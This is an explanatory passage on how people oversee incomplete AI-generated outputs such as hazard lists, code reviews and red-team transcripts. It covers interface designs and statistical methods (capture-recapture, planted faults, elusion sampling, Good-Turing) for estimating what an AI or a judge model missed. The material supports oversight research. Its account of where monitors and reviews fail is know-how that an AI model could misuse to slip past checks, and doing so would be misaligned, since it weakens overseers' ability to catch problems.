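Fox and colleagues did not test people on their notes. For comparison, they cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted faults. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, a quarter to a third of each.

This is evidence against the idea that people are especially blind to omissions. Physicians know what a good reply to a patient should contain, so they may compare the draft with that expectation rather than only checking what it says. In a study by Yang and colleagues, human reviewers also pointed out missing content in agent instruction files far more often than AI reviewers did.

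This result doesn't show that AI drafts are harmless. The physicians missed most of the errors and most of the omissions, and the comparison doesn't show how many of the omitted points they would have included if they had written the messages themselves. The detection ratio could therefore be well below 1 even though the physicians caught omissions and errors equally often. The task also differed from checking medical notes, and people can do better in other conditions. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which clinicians who had the source document caught about half of the omissions.

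### Without a transcript

The pipeline works because a consultation has a transcript that contains the facts the note should record. Extracting those facts is easier than checking whether the note includes them. On 27 consultations that Fox and colleagues wrote themselves, their method recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had put in. With a risk list, checking is the easier step, since a model can easily check whether the list mentions fire. Working out what the list should include is harder, because no document contains every way a new system can fail.

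Safety standards can partly replace the transcript, because a model can turn each requirement into a question about the list. But a standard may help least with the hazards that the first AI missed. Suppose a robot has 100 hazards and a standard names 80 of them. The first AI has learned from the standard, so its list includes 70 of those 80 but only 5 of the other 20. A second AI that checks the list perfectly against the standard will find only 10 of the 25 missing hazards, or 40 percent, even though the standard names 80 percent of all the hazards.

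Incident records add failures that nobody foresaw, including some that standards don't yet cover. But for a new kind of system, the available records describe older systems with different users and parts. They also contain few examples of rare failures, which may be the most harmful.

Pooled human reviews are incomplete too. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) sorted the reviews of 3,900 machine-learning papers into 23 categories of comment. A single reviewer covered 5.1 categories on average, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2. One expert's review is therefore a poor master list, and adding reviewers brings in topics the first one left out. These figures don't measure what share of a paper's problems the reviewers found, because a paper need not have a problem in every category.

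A system diagram can be a source of questions about risk even if the system has never had an accident. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for identifying accidents that unsafe commands could cause. A command can be unsafe because a controller fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. The tool creates a separate entry for each of these four possibilities for every command. A language model must then describe the danger in each entry or explain why there is none, so it can't leave a possibility unaddressed. A robot with 12 commands would have 48 entries.

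But the model also writes the description of the controllers and commands, which may be incomplete. If it leaves out a command, all four entries for that command will be missing too. If it includes the robot's warning signal but not the resident who must respond to it, the tool's output may never include the possibility that the resident is confused. Checking the diagram for missing people, parts and connections before anyone generates hazards from it could be a good use of the overseer's time.

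Tetteh and colleagues also had the tool analyse its own design. They checked the results against 29 safety principles they had written for such tools, 21 about the content of an analysis and 8 about the system around it, such as logging every call to the model. With two Claude models, the output reflected 18 of the 21 content principles and all 8 system principles. With a weaker pair of models, it reflected 12 of the 21 and 3 of the 8. The choice of model matters a great deal, but the test only measures how well a tool recovers problems its developers already knew about. The scoring also relied on keywords, which can show that an analysis mentions a subject but not that it deals with it properly. Tetteh and colleagues report that an earlier result, which seemed to show full coverage, failed to replicate under stricter conditions.

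### More reviewers, similar gaps

A second AI is most useful when it misses different things from the first, but evidence from scientific peer review suggests that AIs often have similar blind spots. *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which scientists assessed criticisms of papers in Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers raised issues that human reviewers had missed, but the issues raised by different AI reviewers overlapped strongly.

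Asking the same model again may not help much either. Chen and colleagues asked each of four older models for the same lists ten times and pooled the answers. The pools contained at most 55 percent of the correct entries. When the models filtered their own pools, the resulting lists were no better overall than lists from a single attempt.

Zhang and colleagues had an AI system review 271 papers, then ran it again with three times as many calls to the model. The system missed a major weakness, or left one unresolved, in 39 papers the first time and still did so in 37 the second time. Papers on which it made a major criticism that was unfounded or too broad rose from 42 to 47. Other AI models searched for the missed weaknesses and judged them, so these figures would not include a weakness that all the models overlooked.

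Zhang and colleagues' alternative checks the existing criticisms against the paper before looking for new ones. It then searches once with the revised list, to target its gaps, and once without it, to avoid dividing up the subject the same way. Using about as many calls as the longer run, this system missed or failed to resolve a major weakness on 34 papers and made an unfounded or overly broad major criticism on 22. The reduction in poor criticisms is large, but the reduction in omissions is small enough to be due to chance.

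Two AI lists can also look more different than they are. An early version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool reported complete disagreement between models that had given the same controllers different names. Even after the developers began matching entries by shared words, the tool found far fewer matches than a method based on meaning. An overseer who sees 40 seemingly new entries in a second list should therefore check how many reword hazards from the first list before concluding that the second AI looked for hazards in different places.

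Chen and colleagues give a general argument that no number of reviewers, human or AI, can certify that a list is complete by checking its entries. Two robots could differ only in one hazard that nobody has thought of. Every question about known hazards would get the same answer for both robots, so the answers couldn't show which robot has the extra hazard. To certify completeness, a reviewer needs outside information, such as the total number of hazards. Overseers can at best estimate that number, for example from the overlap between two independently written lists.

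## Which interface designs make people look beyond the list?

Since no AI can certify that a list is complete, an overseer still has to look for what it omits. The tool that displays the list can make that search easier or harder. The right remedy depends on why an overseer fails to add a missing hazard. A prompt to think of more hazards may help an overseer who hasn't thought of the missing ones, but it does little for one who thought of a hazard and dropped it because the AI hadn't mentioned it. Researchers have tested many of these remedies on quiz questions, product descriptions and single decisions, which differ from risk lists in important ways.

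### Prompting people for what is missing

Even experienced people underestimate causes they aren't shown. In 1988, Dubé-Rioux and Russo showed hospitality managers a fault tree with six of the twelve causes in one branch removed. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*, the managers assigned very little of the missing causes' probability to the "all other" category.

Dubé-Rioux and Russo also had managers add their own causes to the tree before judging it. In Gettys and colleagues' experiments on students' majors, a similar step reduced overconfidence.

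A premortem is a more vivid way to ask for missing causes. The psychologist Gary Klein described it in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. Before a project starts, team members imagine that it has already failed, and each writes down reasons why. A team working on an elder-care robot might imagine that a resident died in the first month and explain how. Because the story needs a person in it, someone might think of a confused resident who ignores a warning signal. If the team has already read an AI's list, people may explain the death with one of its entries. The facilitator could prevent this by adding to the scenario that none of the listed hazards caused the death.

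Thinking in concrete terms may help people notice what a list leaves out. In *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* (2014), Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues found that people are more sensitive to missing information when they think of something as near and concrete than when they think of it as distant and abstract.

*Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) tested a prompt that asks people what information they are missing. In the study, 254 university students answered eight general-knowledge questions, each with four possible answers, and said how confident they were in their choices. One group first wrote down two facts they didn't know that would help settle the question. For a question about which of four cars has the largest engine, an unknown might be whether one of them is a sedan or an SUV. Another group used an older technique,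 writing down two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right. A third group did neither.

| What students wrote down first | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Reasons for a rejected answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Two unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |

Overconfidence here is the gap between confidence and accuracy. Listing unknowns reduced it by 8 points, but only 4.3 points came from lower confidence. The rest came from higher accuracy, and that increase could be due to chance. Arguing for a rejected answer, by contrast, raised accuracy significantly but did not change confidence.

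The questions might have been unusually hard, so Walters and colleagues ran another experiment with 250 adults and questions chosen at random from nine topics. When people listed unknowns, their overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8, with no change in accuracy. In topics where people were normally overconfident, it fell from 15.3 points to 6.8. It hardly changed in the other topics, so the prompt doesn't seem to make people doubt everything. However, the difference between the two kinds of topic was just short of statistically significant. Everyone answered ten ordinary questions before the ten with the prompt, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

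This prompt would probably do more to correct an overseer's estimate of the list's coverage than to improve their search, because a low estimate of coverage didn't stop Skitka's students from missing events. A lower estimate could still be useful if it led the overseer to postpone approval or order another analysis. Walters and colleagues point out that the prompt works only for unknowns that people would recognize as relevant once reminded of them. An engineer who knows nothing about dementia is unlikely to write down "whether residents will understand the warning signal".

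### Showing that a description is partial

Consumer researchers call the failure to notice missing information "omission neglect". A warning is the easiest remedy, but general warnings have not worked well. The students who read the pruned car diagrams, Skitka's students, and the people who used Google DeepMind's fact-checker were all warned, and they still made large errors. The warnings may have helped a little, but none of these experiments included an unwarned group for comparison.

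More specific reminders seem to work better. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) had 83 students read a description of a car that gave its price and three good features. Some also read about a second car at a similar price, with six other good features. On a scale from −4 to +4, students who read about both cars rated the first one 0.66 on average, compared with 1.29 for students who read only about the first.

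Students who saw one description also tended to name its three features when they said what matters in a car, but those who saw both descriptions didn't favor those features. The second description apparently reminded them of what the first left out, although the first car may also have looked worse next to a car with more advantages.

A risk tool could offer a similar comparison by showing an earlier robot's hazard list beside the new robot's. An engineer might notice that the earlier list had a section on how residents respond to alarms and that the new list has none. This suggestion extrapolates from car ratings, and a second view doesn't always help. In DeepMind's experiment, opposing AI arguments made no clear difference to accuracy.

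In another experiment, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues had 98 students read about a car with three good features, then divide 100 percentage points of importance among the features on a list. The short list contained those three features and an entry for "all other attributes". The long list added six features.

Students who used the short list gave the three described features 80.8 percent of the weight and left 19 percent for the catch-all, whereas those who used the long list gave the same three features 34.7 percent. The short-list group then rated the car 1.65, compared with 0.31 for the long-list group.

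Sanbonmatsu and colleagues conclude that people judge partial descriptions more sensibly if they consider their criteria first. However, the experimenters supplied the criteria, and students saw them only after reading the description. The students may also have responded mainly to the number of entries. If they had given every entry an equal share, the three features would have received 75 percent on the short list and 30 percent on the long one, close to the actual figures.

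Nobody can give an overseer a complete list of hazards. A tool could instead ask overseers which kinds of hazard matter for the system, and show the AI's entries only after they answer. The car experiment doesn't show whether people who had to choose their own headings would benefit as much. Neither remedy significantly reduced students' confidence in their ratings, so an overseer might judge a system more cautiously and still feel just as sure.

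*Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026) describes how consumers who notice missing information often fill the gap with an inference, which makes them confident again. An overseer who notices that a list doesn't mention fire might likewise infer that the AI checked for fire and found no danger. A better display would distinguish hazards that the AI looked for and didn't find from those it never considered.

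### Displaying what the AI did not examine

A scope statement at the top of a list could name what the list leaves out, for example "This list covers mechanical and electrical hazards, and does not cover how residents interpret the robot's signals." That should be more useful than "This list may not be exhaustive," which gives an overseer little to act on, because it supplies a missing heading. In the fault-tree experiments, people could fill in many of the causes under a heading once they saw it.

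The tool could also show the instructions the AI received, so that readers can spot the kind of narrow request that Shin studied. But a scope statement can include only the omissions its author knows about, so an AI can describe its instructions more reliably than its blind spots.

A map of unexamined areas would give more detail. It could show the number of listed hazards beside each component in the system diagram and separately mark components that the AI didn't consider. An overseer could start with the unexamined areas. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built could support such a map because it already makes the model address every command. The map would still omit anything missing from the diagram.

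In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) tested a series of prototypes with related designs for code review on eight people. One prototype took reviewers through a code change step by step, with the programmer's explanation of each part. In the first test, all three participants used this guide and none skipped any of the changes. Jetzen and colleagues noted that the guide could also bias reviewers' comments, since they read the programmer's account before forming their own view.

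Small design choices can change how people interpret a display. In another prototype, participants took a green background behind the advice to mean that the items were already complete. A map that colored examined components green might similarly lead an overseer to skip them, even though a component with five listed hazards can easily have others that the list leaves out.

The list could also end with a catch-all entry that the overseer must fill in before approving the system. In the car experiments, people gave the catch-all far too low a number. Asking the overseer to name hazards instead may work better, as support theory would predict.

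People may still do the minimum when a design encourages them to do more. Jetzen and colleagues tested a form for review comments with three empty fields, meant to encourage people to think of several possible solutions. Participants gave only one, and some felt overwhelmed. After participants asked for something that took less effort, the researchers replaced the form with a quick search for solutions. Some people then selected a solution without writing any further explanation. The researchers studied only how people used the designs and did not measure bias or the number of faults people found.

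An overseer who has to fill in a catch-all entry could write "none" or add a trivial hazard. A later reader might then take the entry as a sign of a thorough search.

### Recording findings before the list appears

A tool can hide the AI's list until the overseer has recorded their own findings, so that the list doesn't influence their search. Siddique favored this order in a theoretical comparison, and Tufano and colleagues recommended it but did not test it.

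Designers call such steps cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt a quick judgment and make people think it through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first one.

According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding information or making people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's recommendation reduces automation bias more reliably than explaining the recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues tested such steps with AI advice in 2021. Explanations have a mixed record. In five studies with 731 participants, they reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task without it.

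Later tests of forcing functions have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In another experiment, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of an AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the whole solution, so holding information back is not always best.

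These experiments measured whether people accepted bad recommendations. An incomplete risk list may contain no bad entries, so we can't infer the detection ratio for people who commit first from these results. Committing first is also a much larger task with a risk list, because people have to do their own hazard analysis rather than answer a single question, which may take a minute.

However, the first analysis does not have to take all the available time. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85 percent of a system's failure modes in 40 hours, with each hour adding less than the one before, as in Lijo's formula. Suppose also that the AI's list contains 65 percent of the failure modes and the detection ratio is 0.55. If the engineer works for 40 hours with the list in view, coverage reaches 81 percent. The engineer would reach the same coverage by working alone for about 13 hours,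 then opening the list and adding all its correct entries.

With a detection ratio of 0.9, the engineer would need about 31 hours alone to match 40 hours with the list, so committing first would save much less. Both figures exclude the time needed to check the AI's entries and are based on the assumption that the failure modes the AI omits are no harder for the engineer to find than the others.

A written record can also protect findings that an overseer might otherwise drop, because a colleague can ask why the overseer deleted a hazard after seeing the AI's list. People may also be more attached to what they have found themselves. *The Mere Search Effect* (Kim and Hedgcock, 2025) found that consumers rely more on missing product information when they have had to search for it. An overseer might therefore defend an unlisted hazard more firmly, but also rank it above a more serious one that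 the AI found.

Another possible drawback is that an overseer who writes a list first could find more of the failure modes and still overestimate how many they had found. Gettys and colleagues saw that people who generated their own hypotheses were overconfident.

### When developers want the list first

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of presenting an AI code review at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten employees, most of them software engineers, each reviewed two of the company's code changes. For one change, the AI supplied a summary and pointed out possible problems at the start. For the other, it responded only when the reviewer asked a question. The researchers chose the on-demand design partly because Tufano and colleagues' work had raised the concern that highlighted lines can make reviewers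 miss problems elsewhere.

Participants generally preferred to have the AI's review at the start, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some would rather ask for help on demand when they knew the code well. One developer worried about getting "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. The same developer suggested that the AI first summarise what the code does, and that the reviewer then look for problems before asking the AI whether there are any more.

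Showing reviewers a summary of the code first and the list of problems later is worth testing properly, because the summary still helps them understand the code before they see the list. But a summary can also steer their search, for instance by leaving out the part of the code that contains the fault.

The experiment measured people's preferences but did not count the defects they found. The on-demand version also let reviewers consult the AI immediately, without first committing to their own assessment. Because the participants were ten volunteers from one company, the results are more useful for identifying developers' possible objections than for estimating how common each preference is.

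The developers' preferences may be reasonable even if an upfront list does weaken the search. With a detection ratio of 0.55, a reviewer who would find 36 percent of the problems alone gains from any list that names more than about 20 percent of them. For a reviewer who would find 85 percent alone, the list has to name more than about 72 percent. Reviewers who know the code well therefore have more reason than newcomers to search before seeing the AI's list. The WirelessCar developers divided the two versions in roughly this way, preferring the upfront list for unfamiliar code and the other version for familiar code.

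### Costs and workarounds

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that, in earlier research, the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also increase mental effort and make people perform worse.

Participants in an experiment usually have to complete the step, but people at work can get around it, for example by typing one obvious hazard to unlock the AI's list. People can also ignore an optional remedy. When Jetzen and colleagues added a way to ask an expert for feedback, most participants didn't use it. Some felt experienced enough without it, and others didn't want to bother a senior colleague.

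Prompts that ask for more hazards will also produce more false alarms. If one suggestion in ten is real and each takes two hours to investigate, finding a real hazard takes an average of 20 hours, which is worthwhile only if the hazard is serious. False alarms can also make people stop paying attention. A WirelessCar engineer said that when automated checks produce too many false alarms, developers stop reading the results and miss the real issues.

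Teams could reserve the more demanding remedies for systems where a missed hazard would do serious harm. One WirelessCar developer favored letting the AI do most of the work on small, low-risk changes. For a new robot or a radiotherapy system, the team could require an independent first analysis. Teams should not use the AI's list to decide which systems are low-risk, because a system will look safer than it is if the list omits its worst hazard.

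## How can an overseer estimate how much is missing?

An overseer who looks for risks beyond the list must eventually decide to stop. Feeling that the list is complete is a poor reason to stop, but biologists, software engineers and lawyers have ways of estimating how much a search has missed.

### Overlap between two searches

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by capture-recapture. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second group and count the marked ones. If the second group includes half of the marked animals, it probably includes about half of all the animals. The same reasoning works for two independent searches for problems. If one search finds *n*₁ problems, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* are on both lists, then

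estimated total *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose an AI names 30 problems, a person working alone finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The person found half of the problems the AI named, so they probably found about half of all the problems, which makes the total about 40. Together the lists name 35 different problems, so about 5 are missing.

Now suppose the person reads the AI's list first, and 18 of the person's 20 problems are also on the AI's list. The estimated total falls to about 33. Together the lists contain 32 problems, so only one or two seem to be missing. But if the system really has 40 problems, 8 are missing. Reading the AI's list first has left more problems unfound and lowered the estimate of how many are missing.

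| | AI | Person | On both lists | Different problems named | Estimated total | Apparently missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 30 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Person reads the AI's list first | 30 | 20 | 18 | 32 | 33 | 1 |
| Person keeps every AI entry and adds two | 30 | 32 | 30 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| Searches independent, but five matches go unnoticed | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

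When a reviewer keeps every entry on the AI's list, the formula's estimate of missing risks is always zero. The overseer therefore needs a record of what the reviewer found before seeing the list. Alpizar-Jara et al., in *Captura-recaptura em software inspecções*, raise the same concern about human reviewers who know about faults that others have found.

Running one model twice doesn't provide two independent searches either. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested AI reviewers on hardware designs by having three models each judge the same designs five times. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93 to 94 percent of the designs. Different models can also share blind spots, so a person and an AI are probably a better pair than two AIs.

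The last row of the table shows what happens if the overseer fails to notice that two differently worded entries describe the same problem. False entries also inflate the estimate. If 6 of the AI's 30 problems turn out not to exist, and none of them is on the person's list, removing them lowers the estimated total from 40 to 32. The overseer should check and match the entries before applying the formula.

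### Results from software inspection

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on documents with known defects. Software professionals at NASA had each searched requirements documents containing 15 to 29 defects, and the researchers grouped their results to simulate teams of different sizes. The formula's median estimate was 45 percent too low with two inspectors, and a version of the same method was 34 percent too low with three. None of the six methods the researchers tested was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors.

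The estimates tend to be low because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose a robot has 20 obvious hazards and 20 obscure ones, and each searcher has a 90 percent chance of finding each obvious hazard and a 10 percent chance of finding each obscure one. Each searcher finds about 20 hazards, and about 16 of these are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 25. Together the two lists name 24, so only one hazard seems to be missing when 16 actually are. The error would be smaller if the AI and the person had trouble with different hazards, but the NASA data can't show whether they do.

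Briand and colleagues also tried multiplying the estimates by a correction based on the errors for other documents. This didn't work for teams of two or three, because estimates that had been much too low stayed too low and nearly correct ones became too high. For teams of four or more experienced inspectors, they recommend a method that allows for differences in how hard defects are to find.

An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give the example of a team that finds 20 of a document's 30 defects and wants to find at least 57 percent. If the team estimates the total at 24, it believes it has found 83 percent of the defects, when it has found 67 percent. Both figures are above 57 percent, so the team is right to stop.

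They simulated pairs of inspectors under 48 conditions and used the estimates to decide whether a document needed another inspection. The best method was a small correction to the formula that also works when the two lists have nothing in common:

*N* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

In most conditions, this led to better decisions than never inspecting again. It did slightly worse in several conditions where the inspectors had already found most of the defects, and the decisions were often less than 70 percent accurate. An overseer could reasonably treat a high estimate as a reason to keep looking, but a low one is weak evidence that the search is complete.

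People's estimates may be better than the earlier experiments suggest. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a study in which professional inspectors estimated their own effectiveness with a median error of zero. Individual inspectors could still have been far off, and they were judging their own searches, not the coverage of an AI's list.

### Planted faults

Another method is to plant known faults and count how many the search catches. Mills proposed this for software testing in 1972. Suppose an overseer plants 10 faults in a design. The AI's list includes 6 of them, and a reviewer with the list finds 2 of the other 4, so the search has caught 80 percent of the planted faults. If it has also found 24 real problems, the estimated total is 24 / 0.8 = 30, so about 6 real problems are still missing.

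This works even if the reviewer has read the AI's list. It also measures how well the reviewer finds what the list omits, in this case two faults out of four. If other reviewers examine the same design without the list, comparing the two rates gives the detection ratio.

A small number of planted faults gives only a rough estimate. If people catch 8 out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 44 to 97 percent. The total number of real problems could then be from about 25 to 54.

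The method also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, but they are often easier. Mahmud tested this by giving 12 AI models real and planted bugs in the same 42 hardware designs. In 504 trials of each kind, the models missed 28 real bugs (5.6 percent) but only 9 planted ones (1.8 percent). An overseer who relied on the planted bugs would have expected only about a third as many missed real bugs as there were. Mahmud suggests that the planted bugs were easier to find because they often change one visible symbol, while the real bugs, mostly from AI code generators, were part of code that looked right. The gap could be larger or smaller for human reviewers.

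The choice of faults can make a search look better too. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), random testing found every planted fault, but the researchers had used only faults that were easy to detect. Reusing real mistakes should help. The NASA experiments used defects that people had made while writing the documents or had discovered later in development, though somebody had eventually noticed each of them.

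An overseer could hold back five confirmed entries from the AI's hazard list and see how many the reviewer finds. Nobody would have to damage the design or remember to repair it. The result would probably overstate the reviewer's ability to find missing hazards, because an AI had already found these five.

### Sampling what the AI set aside

In large lawsuits, lawyers use software to pick out relevant documents from collections too big to read. To estimate how much the software missed, they can read a random sample of the documents it set aside. They call the share of set-aside documents that are relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95 percent confidence.

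A low elusion rate can still mean that much is missing. Suppose the software finds 10,000 relevant documents and sets aside a million others. If 1 percent of the documents it set aside are relevant, it has missed another 10,000 and found only half of the relevant documents.

An overseer can use the same method on transcripts from automated red-teaming. Suppose Petri produces 1,554 conversations and its judge model flags 100 of them. A reviewer reads 150 of the other 1,454, chosen at random, and finds no misbehavior. The reviewer can then be 95 percent confident that at most 27 of the unflagged conversations contain misbehavior. This estimate assumes the reviewer can recognize misbehavior that the judge missed.

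Some failures won't appear in the transcripts because they happen only occasionally. If a prompt makes a model misbehave 2 percent of the time, there is an 82 percent chance that ten attempts will show nothing wrong. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) therefore proposes ranking the prompts that have produced no failures so far and testing the most suspicious ones more often.

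An overseer could sample parts of the system, since a hazard list doesn't come with a set of rejected hazards to sample. If a robot's analysis has 48 combinations of command and error, an expert who hasn't seen the AI's list could analyse 12 of them, chosen at random. If the expert found 3 hazards that the list omits, that would suggest about 12 omissions across all 48 combinations. This estimate wouldn't include hazards that arise from several commands together or from anything missing from the description of the robot.

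### Findings that appear only once

Repeated findings also help an overseer estimate how much is missing. If nearly every new test reveals a failure already seen, the search has probably found most of the common ones. If many failures have appeared only once, others probably haven't been found yet.

Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns this into a number:

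chance that the next test shows something new ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of tests

Suppose 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations each contain a kind of failure that appears in none of the others. The estimated chance that the next conversation will show a new kind of failure is then 5 percent, because if each conversation were set aside in turn and compared with the other 999, 50 of the 1,000 would show a new kind.

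A bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) implies, with 95 percent confidence, that an estimate from 1,000 tests is within about 16 percentage points of the truth. The actual error will usually be much smaller.

The estimate also doesn't show how many kinds of failure are missing, since a 5 percent chance could come from one fairly common kind or hundreds of rare ones. A related method, Chao's estimator, uses the number of kinds seen once, *f*₁, and twice, *f*₂, to estimate a minimum for the number not yet seen:

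unseen kinds ≥ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

With 50 kinds seen once and 25 seen twice, the minimum is 50.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, adapt this approach to deciding when to stop testing an AI. A developer who checks the estimate after every test might stop when it happens to be too low. Their method instead calculates an upper limit on the chance of a new failure, designed to have a 95 percent chance of never being too low during testing.

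The researchers tested the method on records of people working with AI coding agents, in which another AI had sorted the failures into 538 categories. The true chance that the next session would show a new kind of failure started at about 15 percent and slowly fell below 10. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance was below 10 percent. When a cheaper AI labeler did most of the labeling and the researchers used correct labels for only some sessions, the method needed fewer correct labels (896) but more sessions (8,943).

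These figures depend on what counts as a new kind of failure. The chance of finding a new one would fall sooner with broader categories. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that treating paraphrases as different items makes more of them seem new. But an overseer still needs the duplicates, because a Good-Turing estimate depends on how often each finding recurred. Nair and colleagues discarded 67 duplicates from their AI-generated failure modes. A team using Good-Turing would need to record such duplicates before discarding them.

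Good-Turing also requires tests that resemble ordinary use, or differ from it in a known way. Red-teamers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, and *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding such an input doesn't show how often the failure occurs. A red team that keeps repeating one successful trick will produce few findings that appear only once, so its search will look nearly complete.

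Some red-team reports use "coverage" in a different sense. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage by how many of six threat categories the tests have triggered. Even a full score can't show whether the list is missing a category.

### Failures that no searcher can find

None of these methods can detect a kind of failure that no searcher can find. If the system in the first example had 10 more problems that neither the AI nor the person could recognize, the lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 40 although the true total would be 50. Nobody would plant a fault of an unknown kind, and a reader who came across one in a random sample might not realize it was a fault.

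Using different kinds of searchers can narrow this gap. A nurse who has worked with dementia patients might notice that a resident could misunderstand the robot's warning signal, while two engineers and an AI might all miss it. The nurse's list might overlap so little with the others that the formula gives an implausibly high total, but the new hazards would be more useful than a precise estimate.

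Rare failures are also hard to detect by sampling, even when everyone would recognize them. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 74 percent chance of not appearing in 3,000 tests. If people then have a million conversations with the system, it will happen about 100 times. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how serious a failure is, so a very small chance of something new could still be unacceptable.

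### Would an estimate change what overseers do?

There seems to be no experiment on whether overseers search differently when they're shown an estimate of how much an AI's list omits. The nearest evidence, from software companies, isn't encouraging. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of the respondents had never inspected anything a second time. They also cite a report from AT&T that teams didn't reinspect some software modules even though the inspection data indicated that they should. Neither case tested an estimate of missing problems, and a deadline could explain why a team ignored the data.

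Research on capture-recapture has focused on how accurate the estimates are. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found that most software engineering studies evaluated the methods. They concluded that the field needed more experience applying them.

A number alone may not improve the search, as Skitka's experiment suggested. A rule might work better. For example, a company could decide in advance to require another independent analysis if the estimate exceeds three missing hazards, whatever the overseer thinks of the list.

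Such a rule would give reviewers under deadline pressure a reason to lower the estimate. Briand and colleagues warn that rules based on defect counts can similarly tempt inspectors to find just enough defects to pass. With capture-recapture, the easiest way to lower the estimate is to copy entries from the AI's list, so someone else should withhold that list until the reviewer has finished.
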